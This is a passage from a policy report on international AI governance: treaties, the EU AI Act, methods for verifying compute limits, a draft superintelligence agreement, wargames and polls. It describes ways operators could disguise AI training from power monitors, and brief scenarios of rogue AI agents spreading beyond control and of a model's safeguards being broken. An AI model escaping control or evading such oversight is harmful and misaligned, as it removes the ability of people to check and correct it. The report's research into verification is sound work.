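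A middle course is also possible, in which supporters take a text blocked in a consensus forum to the General Assembly. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did this in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted the treaty by a large majority. That worked because only three states objected, and most of the large arms exporters were not among them. It would be harder with two of the largest military powers opposed.

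### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes much further than the other two attempts. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, and for developers of general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for banned uses and 3% for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. But like the Council of Europe's convention, the Act exempts military and national security uses.

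The EU could pass a binding AI law because its members had already agreed to make such laws by majority. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models. Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked the law.

The Act also applies to companies whose governments never agreed to it, because it covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. A company can avoid the rules by keeping its models off the EU market. McBride and Thierer (2025) say in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that Europe's digital rules as a whole have led many AI companies to withhold models from European users.

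Supporters hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy EU rules or companies follow them everywhere. The Act's idea of sorting AI by risk has spread more easily than its penalties. South Korea has come fairly close to copying the Act. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and has special duties for high-impact uses and very large models, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised at least a year without fines. Japan's 2025 law has no fines.

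The EU has begun to retreat from parts of its programme. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. That July, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Such changes need the approval of the Parliament and the member states. The proposal did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, so it is stronger evidence about Europe's resolve to regulate hiring software than about its resolve to regulate frontier AI.

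The Commission's reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late. They were, but they were already late in July, when it refused a pause. In between, European industry kept complaining about competitiveness, and President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Each of these probably played a part, and the order of events doesn't show which mattered most. A binding law can evidently weaken under the same pressures as a declaration, but the EU has to weaken it publicly, by amending the legal text.

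### Breadth, depth and the great powers

| | States taking part | What it demands | The leading AI powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Broad principles, with much discretion | The US has signed but is not bound, and China is outside |
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | 128 | Nothing yet | Both take part |
| Mine Ban Treaty | About 160 | A complete ban | Both are outside |
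| EU AI Act | 27 | Detailed duties, with fines | Neither takes part, but their companies must comply in Europe |

Each approach in the table has a drawback. When all states must agree, the least willing one decides what the rule says, and on military technology that is usually a great power. When willing states go ahead alone, they can ask more of each other, but the rule does not bind the states with most of the capability. This was tolerable for landmines because each country that gave up its mines made its own fields safer. A limit on frontier AI would not protect its members in that way if the United States and China stayed out.

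The trade-off can be avoided. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and includes nearly every country and all the great powers, although the great powers had little use for chemical weapons by the time it was agreed. Li Yan (2026), in *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a gradual way around the problem. Li, who works at a research institute in Beijing, wants governments to use "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms", and to set risk thresholds and "red lines" on a scientific basis. A narrow rule that the United States and China both accepted would cover few countries at first, but others could join later, much as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

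### The case against AI safety treaties

McBride and Thierer argued in Lawfare in January 2025 that the United States should not accept any binding limits on AI. They say people cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means even within one country, so a global definition is unachievable. The Council of Europe's convention, one of their examples, partly supports them, because its principles are broad enough for governments with very different policies to accept. But a treaty need not define safe AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how many missiles each could keep without agreeing on what made a government legitimate. A duty to report certain accidents, or a ceiling on computing power, would similarly need only a definition of the accident or the ceiling.

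They worry mainly that only one side would keep its word. They argue that states cheat when their security is at stake and that AI agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", so rivals would catch up while American companies held back. This is a strong objection to a treaty without checks, as Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention showed. It is weaker against a reciprocal agreement that each side could leave once it caught the other cheating. Their conclusion also requires that the United States be better off racing than if both sides held back. To support this, they cite research that AI is unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats. However, the June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models suggests that the American government no longer treats the dangers of AI as hypothetical.

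Democracies also refuse to join international efforts to govern military AI. McBride and Thierer cite China's absence from the 2024 declaration on military AI, but the United States stayed out of the next declaration and sided with Russia in Geneva.

McBride and Thierer's argument about monitoring is stronger. They expect the transparency-security trade-off to make inspections unworkable, because companies and governments are very unlikely to open their models and code to a rival's inspectors. They add that training advanced systems is rapidly becoming cheaper, so more countries and companies would need watching. The strength of the objection to inspections depends on how much inspectors could learn about a data centre without seeing what its owner wants to keep secret, so better drafting can't answer it.

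## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be verified

To check a limit on frontier AI, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are, what they are computing and whether any model breaks the limit. They could count chips and visit data centres, much as arms control inspectors once counted missiles and visited launch sites. Checking what the chips are computing, or what a model can do, is harder because of the transparency-security trade-off, in which the access needed to verify compliance could also expose secrets that matter to the inspected country's security.

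*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the AI work a state declares from the work it does not. For declared work, inspectors confirm that the declaration is true and that the models meet the rules. They then have to rule out undeclared work, both inside known data centres and at unreported sites. A perfect check of every known data centre would be of little use if a rival had a large hidden one.

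### The main methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and think each could eventually verify compliance by itself. They limit the proposal to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt most universities and small companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers a wider range of mechanisms, including the site inspections and connection limits at the bottom of the table.

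| Method | How it works | What it reveals | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a tamper-resistant log of their work | Potentially everything a chip has run | High, unless the analysis stays confidential | Basic versions exist, but versions that resist a state need years of research |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | High, unless inspectors see only coded fingerprints | Design stage |
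| Power meters and other sensors | Instruments outside the chips take readings, and trusted computers rerun samples of declared work | What kind of work the chips do and, with reruns, roughly how much | Low for meters, higher for reruns | Tests on single chips and in simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Whatever the informant knows | Low | Ready |
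| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers and officials | Contradictions and undeclared projects | Moderate | Ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and similar sources | Varies from case to case | High, and without consent | In use |
| Site inspections | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | The number and location of chips | Moderate, because inspectors enter the site but need no code | Ready, if states allow access |
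| Connection limits | Slow links let groups of chips serve users but not train a large model together | Little about the work itself | Moderate | Needs small changes to existing technology |

Several layers of verification together should catch more violations than any one alone. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would expose it 98% of the time. But whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence could all fail for the same reason, such as a small and loyal staff. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the six layers would be equivalent to four independent ones, and the chance would fall to 94%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often any layer would succeed against a determined state.

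The layers of verification that rely on people need the least preparation. America's securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Governments could soon offer similar rewards, and asylum, to people who report hidden data centres.

A chip's response time might also help to prove where it is. Servers in known places would send the chip a message and time its reply. If the reply took one millisecond, the chip could be no more than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Scher and Thiergart warn that this works only if the owner cannot extract the chip's secret key, and that current chips probably need better protection.

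### Finding the chips

New AI chips are easier to track than existing ones because only a few companies can make them or supply what their production requires. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, one makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could stop production at any factory that refused to cooperate.

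Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI knows the locations of far fewer, because its catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the others, but think around a million might remain unaccounted for.

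Satellites can find large data centres. In one open-source test, a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample that could draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Small data centres look much like other commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed, although hiding one near the top of that range would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may well do better than public researchers at finding such sites.

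### Telling training from other work

Many proposed agreements would let companies keep running finished models but stop them from training more powerful ones, so inspectors would have to tell running from training. An outside power meter is attractive for this because it reads no code and the operator cannot rewrite its measurements.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software identified the type of work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways and tested an improved detector on each disguise without first training it on that disguise. It caught at least 99%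 of three kinds but only 48–88% of the fourth. Adding a rule for the fourth kind raised its detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor only from recordings of permitted work and had it flag everything else, because a detector built from examples of cheating may miss new kinds. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes of training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator corrupts the recordings of permitted work, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure, so inspectors would have to control how those recordings are made.

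If each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, which is too little evidence to establish it, but even a rate 100 times lower would mean more than 100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the readings or measure the whole building.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried the second approach. The chips in a large training run compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% rate of false alarms. The most effective disguise hid training from up to 73% of the five-minute checks. Over a full day, the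 method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one false alarm a day across 1,000 data centres. In small experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

These are good results for a cheap and fairly unintrusive instrument, but every power trace came from a model of a data centre. Other computing work can also set off the detector if its power use rises and falls in a similar rhythm. The next step would be a trial in a working data centre where a separate team tries to fool the meter.

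Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, inspectors with only a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity for the kind of arithmetic it had declared. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. Giving inspectors much more access, including the right to rerun declared work, reduced the figure to 5.9%.

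### Checking the declared work and the model

Rerunning part of a training run gives direct evidence that a declaration about the run is true. Reruns need a data centre that both sides trust, and the United States and China have none for this purpose. Mathematical proofs could in principle give the same assurance without revealing the data, but according to *OVIG* (2026) they still take too much computation for routine use on large models.

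Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to supply the records for such checks. It would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and compute a short code, or fingerprint, for all data passing through them. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints. They could later pick some at random and have the operator submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would report whether the work was as declared. If an operator had falsified one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 at random would detect this 96% of the time.

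The operator and the inspectors could each watch the device's output through passive optical splitters, so neither would have to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device should make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre unnoticed, though it would not stop the work itself.

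A treaty might also limit what models can do, but this is harder to verify than a limit on their size. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts can compare with objective standards, whereas AI has no equivalent test for harmful outcomes. Inspectors could confirm that a model scored below 20% on an agreed test of, say, biological weapons knowledge, but not that the test had found everything dangerous in the model. This is a further reason to limit the computing used in training, although the amount of computing is only a rough guide to a model's danger.

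### A draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty with limits that these methods would have to verify. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start slightly below the scale of some leading models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24. Other proposals would set the ban at 10^25 or 10^27.

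The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the banned level, so smaller groups of chips could not easily break the main rule. The draft also covers chip factories, as well as research that would make AI more capable or easier to hide.

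| Part of the draft | What methods in 2026 could support | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Inspectors on site could review the code and approve each declared run | Measuring the amount of computing from power use alone |
| Moving chips to declared sites | Finding most data centres with 10,000 chips or more | Finding every group of 100 chips or fewer |
| Monitoring of chip production | Following new chips from a few large factories | Accounting for all the chips that smugglers have already moved |
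| Checks on chip use | Inspectors, cameras and, as a last resort, switching chips off | Remote checks that a state could not defeat |
| Limits on research | Interviews, informants and auditors at known companies | Detecting small experiments |
| Tests of trained models | Running agreed tests on declared models | Proving that a model is safe |

The text gives governments 120 days to find and move every group of chips above the limit, but the schedule in its appendix sets day 100 for groups of about 100 chips and the second year for groups of 16. The schedule is probably more realistic, and a government that took the 120-day deadline literally might accuse a rival of cheating when the rival was only slow.

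The ban's low threshold also makes errors more serious. Suppose inspectors got the best result from the power study and could rule out all but 5.9% of hidden work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s. By the draft's figures for chip speed, the remainder could reach 10^24 calculations in about two days but would need more than five years to reach 10^27. A less strict ban would be far easier to verify with this method, though it would also permit more dangerous models.

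Limits on research are the hardest part to verify. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft would let anyone own twice that many H100s without monitoring. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to check research therefore relies heavily on people, of whom perhaps tens of thousands have the relevant skills. Many ideas that work in small experiments also need a larger, more visible test. But as AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might talk.

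Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign and suggest building up to the agreement in stages:

- The United States and China issue a joint declaration and start research on verification.
- They set up secure channels, tell each other about their data centres and most important systems, and give notice of large training runs.
- They negotiate limits and test the checks on each other.
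- The full agreement takes effect.

Later stages cover research on making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but they have not announced any exchange of information about data centres or training runs.

### Objections and replies

**Secret models and military sites.** Coded fingerprints and reruns in a secure facility could give inspectors the result of a check without showing them the model. Even a power probe can leak secrets, since researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models. The meter in the data-centre simulations takes millions of times fewer readings than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, so it should reveal much less. For military sites, the draft suggests fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic checks, which are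 the least developed. Its fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify, which few armed forces would accept.

**Hidden data centres.** Plan A expects to miss 1.5% of existing chips, which would be about 300,000 if the world has 20.2 million. A single site with that many should be hard to hide, but 1,000 H100s could reach the computing threshold for the draft's ban in 12 days. The usual reply is that builders, suppliers and staff would have to keep the secret, and that inspectors could demand a visit at short notice. That is a reasonable argument for large projects, but a weaker one for a small site with a few trusted staff.

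Scher and colleagues estimate that more efficient algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10^22 calculations what now takes 10^24, without needing approval. The draft would let officials lower the thresholds, but inspectors would then have to find smaller groups of chips. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, which inspectors are least able to check. Unless that restriction worked fairly well, the agreement would become harder to verify every year.

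Scher argues that inspection bodies should probably be international because national ones might go easy on their own side. The draft agreement gives the United States and China all the data and lets each run its own checks, so neither has to rely on a neutral regulator. But a surprise inspection needs the consent of every member of a council that initially consists of those two countries, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow such a veto. The drafters could remove the inspected country's vote, but the two countries might then refuse to sign.

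### Whether verification or political will comes first

In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring limits how long a pause can last, so better verification could make an agreement more likely by lowering that cost. Koopmanschap and Barten add that reliable checks would let companies keep serving customers instead of shutting down their chips. There is some sign that politicians care about verification. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President Vance, who wondered whether China would pause too when he was asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development.

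Political will also makes verification possible. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology, and governments could grant that access now if they wanted to. Engineers designed the INF Treaty's factory sensor to fit the access that negotiators were willing to allow. The United States and China have not yet tried to negotiate a limit on frontier AI, so inadequate verification technology cannot be the main reason they lack one.

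So the influence runs both ways, but in the nuclear case the available checks seem to have mainly affected what a treaty covered. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly begin with large data centres and leave small groups of chips and most research for later. To cover more, governments would have to start work well before they needed the results. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that could resist a capable state, so leaders who waited for a crisis would have to make do with inspectors, meters and informants.

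## What exercises, surveys and forecasts predict

Researchers can study only indirectly whether leaders would accept a verified limit on AI. They put officials in simulated crises, poll the public or ask forecasters to estimate the probability.

### What people did in simulated crises

RAND runs two-hour exercises in which participants play the US president's senior security advisers. In one scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in game time, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are spreading worldwide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

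The players' advice about China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They thought these responses were incompatible, so the same shock could lead to joint rules or to a confrontation.

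In the second half of the exercise, the organisers told the players who was responsible. Real governments may have to wait much longer to find out. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, accounts of AI's part in it still conflicted. That delay is an argument for the US-China incident channel, if each side would believe the other when it said nobody had ordered an attack.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report, summarises six runs of a different scenario. Players heard that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, then that an American company said it had already built AGI and wanted government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China or speed up American development. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American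 lead for an understanding with Beijing. All the players had the same briefing, so the difference came from their prior beliefs, much as the race models would suggest. Players who expected whoever got AGI first to gain a lasting advantage also wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

Everyone in these exercises played an American, so no Chinese team could accept or refuse an offer. RAND also chose to study crises because it expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises rather than through rules made beforehand. The exercises therefore assume reactive governance and cannot be evidence for it. The same applies to the newer exercises in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten times with 119 participants and concerned a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated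 virus.

Another game, Intelligence Rising, has rival teams. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The higher odds were the moderator's judgement about how China would react, not a result of the players' choices for China. The game was set in 2026. In the real 2026, the US allowed some chip sales to China and the two countries' leaders kept meeting.

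### A workshop in Ottawa and a set of written futures

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that about 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed the organisers' scenarios for 2030, which ranged from a halt in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody could control. The workshop shows what participants feared and proposed, but it didn't test how they would respond to a rival because they didn't play against an opponent.

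Two of the discussions covered nearly the same situation, in which one country has the only superintelligence and can control it. When that country was the United States, participants saw grave dangers, above all a nuclear attack by a rival trying to stop it, but they also debated the benefits. When it was China, participants named no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The groups were small, but the contrast suggests that even officials in an allied country might see a Chinese victory as a disaster worth great risks to prevent, which makes racing more attractive.

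Participants most strongly supported an international agreement when discussing an uncontrollable superintelligence, because they thought the threat of extinction could motivate everyone. They admitted that rivalry might still keep development going, and in the closing session one person said that "mutual disarmament will not happen". Proposals for shared monitoring of AI capabilities and for incident reporting came up repeatedly, and both would require less of governments than a limit on development. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's own list of possible policies includes preparing an agreement that could enforce a moratorium on superintelligence, but they deliberately did not consider political feasibility.

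*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. In one ending, a research group breaks the safeguards on a freely available model in December 2027, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. The United States, the EU and China then rush through matching laws against publishing large models, while an AI summit attracts mostly Western countries. This is a plausible account of how a shock could produce parallel national rules without a treaty, and the national response to WannaCry gives it some support. But because every choice in the scenario was scripted, it is not evidence that governments would act this way.

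The same scenario has AI progress levelling off by late 2026, but AI agents were still improving rapidly in July, according to the UN's scientific panel. Governments planning now can give this scenario less weight, though it isn't a failed forecast, because the think tank chose its scenarios partly for variety.

### Public fear and what people would pay

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of American respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). A month later, 64% of US adults told the polling centre AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, while 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about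 80% considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Since those two shares add up to about 125%, at least a quarter of adults must have rated both that important.

Few voters treat the danger of extinction from AI as a reason to change their vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents expected extinction and still left AI out of their top two, so only about one in 13 of those who expected it ranked AI that high. A president who ignored the concerns of those who ranked it lower would probably lose few votes.

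Pollsters also get different answers when they ask what people would give up for safety. Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Yet most of the 2,000 people surveyed for RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* wanted their country to lead. In a poll by American Compass, a conservative think tank, 58% wanted a complete ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

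A voter could want careful AI companies at home and a chip embargo abroad without supporting a treaty. That combination is closer to isolationism than to a binding agreement. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% of likely voters said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Congress could satisfy them with a law that applied only in the United States. A verified agreement would also require Americans to accept foreign inspectors in their data centres and trust China to accept American ones.

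Many Americans may also misjudge who would gain from a pause. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, although many were unsure. But the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the United States ahead. A voter who thinks China is ahead might oppose a pause because it would preserve China's lead.

### Experiments on the terms of an agreement

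A conjoint experiment can show which terms people care about. Respondents see pairs of proposals whose features vary at random and pick one from each pair. If proposals with a certain feature win more often, that feature must have made them more attractive.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report such an experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation by 12 points, choosing them about 56% of the time against 44% for the alternative. They preferred international rules to national ones by only about 3 points, though the preference was stronger for AI in warfare. Respondents in the two countries that matter most did not share this preference, as the Chinese favored national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

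In a larger experiment, reported in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China in mid-2024 about proposals for a global agreement. The proposals differed in how many countries joined (from 40 to 160), who led the drafting, how the rules would be enforced and what they covered. Respondents cared most about broad participation, but they also favoured UN leadership and some form of enforcement. The effects were modest, and the charted chances of choosing a proposal ranged from roughly 40% to 55%.

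Neither experiment tested the terms that would probably determine whether a treaty on frontier AI succeeds. A proposal with 120 member countries might or might not include China, and China could draft a proposal that doesn't bind it. "Global enforcement" could mean anything from a critical report to inspections of an American company. A better experiment would vary whether China was bound, what inspectors could see and how much economic growth the country would give up.

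The closest evidence on a demanding treaty concerns autonomous weapons. The University of Maryland's CISSM had Americans read arguments for and against a ban, including the warning that enemies could gain the upper hand. Afterwards, 74% wanted their government to work for a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Republicans and Democrats differed by only two points. Despite this support in both parties, the US government still preferred voluntary norms at the Geneva conference in November 2026.

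### Opinion in China and among elites

Evidence from China is thinner and suggests less demand for restraint. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports an Edelman survey in which 54% of people in China said they embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that public survey data on Chinese attitudes to AI are rare, and that 43% of the students it surveyed at two elite universities opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems. Students at such universities may become officials, but their answers are not those of the Party leadership. An article in Lawfare argues that Chinese society has little say over AI policy.

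In parallel surveys reported in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li), Americans and Chinese each trusted their own government most and the rival government least. People elsewhere may not trust an arrangement run by the two powers either. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that people trusted their own countries and the EU to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China. A neutral inspector might ease both problems, if one could be found.

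In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did, but were equally supportive of international rules. Their views are only a rough guide to what officials think, but they suggest that governments may be less cautious than the voters in these polls.

### Forecasts and the wording of the question

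A forecast can be checked only if its question has a date and a clear test. For AI agreements, the wording can decide the answer, as three simple questions about December 2026 show:

| Question | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Have the United States and China made an agreement on AI? | Yes, because both announced an incident channel | No, because neither is known to have accepted a legal duty |
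| Is there a binding treaty on AI? | Yes, because the Council of Europe's convention opened for signature in 2024 | No, because it has not entered into force |
| Is there an international AI agency? | Nearly, because 29 countries agreed in July 2026 to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization | No, because no international body can inspect frontier AI |

According to Friedman, the planners behind Plan A put its chance of happening at 3–15%. That estimate covers one detailed deal, which they themselves recommend, and the United States and China could reach a looser agreement without it. The range is also hard to test. If the deal never happens, someone who said 3% will have given that outcome a 97% chance, and someone who said 15% will have given it 85%. That would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.97 / 0.85, or 1.14. Reaching ten to one would take 18 independent questions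 of this kind, all ending in "no".

Predictions in words are even harder to score. Brooking and colleagues forecast that the UN's Global Dialogue would be geopolitical in substance, but almost any meeting of 193 governments would fit that description. According to the editors' summary in Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage predicts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. That prediction has a date, but even if it comes true, we still won't know whether governments will respond by negotiating or by racing harder.

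### How close this evidence gets to a leader's decision

The exercises come closest to a real decision because former officials had to give advice under pressure. But they separated countering China from seeking an understanding with it more neatly than events in 2026 did. Within a few months, Trump talked about winning the race, tightened the chip controls and accepted an incident channel. A president can combine the two approaches as long as cooperation requires giving up little. The exercises don't show what would happen if a president had to choose between accepting a substantial limit on AI and keeping a substantial lead.

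Polls are more useful for judging what voters would let a president do. An American president who signed a safety agreement with China would probably have public sympathy at first, but might lose it if a campaign accused the president of handing China the lead. The electoral reward for signing would also be small, because so few people vote based on AI. Forecasters can take all of this into account, but they have no independent information about what Trump and Xi are thinking.

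Leaders' beliefs about AGI's military power may matter more than the facts. In an essay in Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, so winning the race might be worth less than many assume. In another, Karl Mueller replies in effect that a government could still attack first if it wrongly believed its rival was about to gain that ability. Exercise organisers could test the effect of such beliefs by giving some groups Fearon's argument in their briefing and others the opposite one, then comparing how many in each recommended a verified limit. Former Chinese officials would have to play the Chinese side, because Americans in that role would only show how they expect Beijing to respond.
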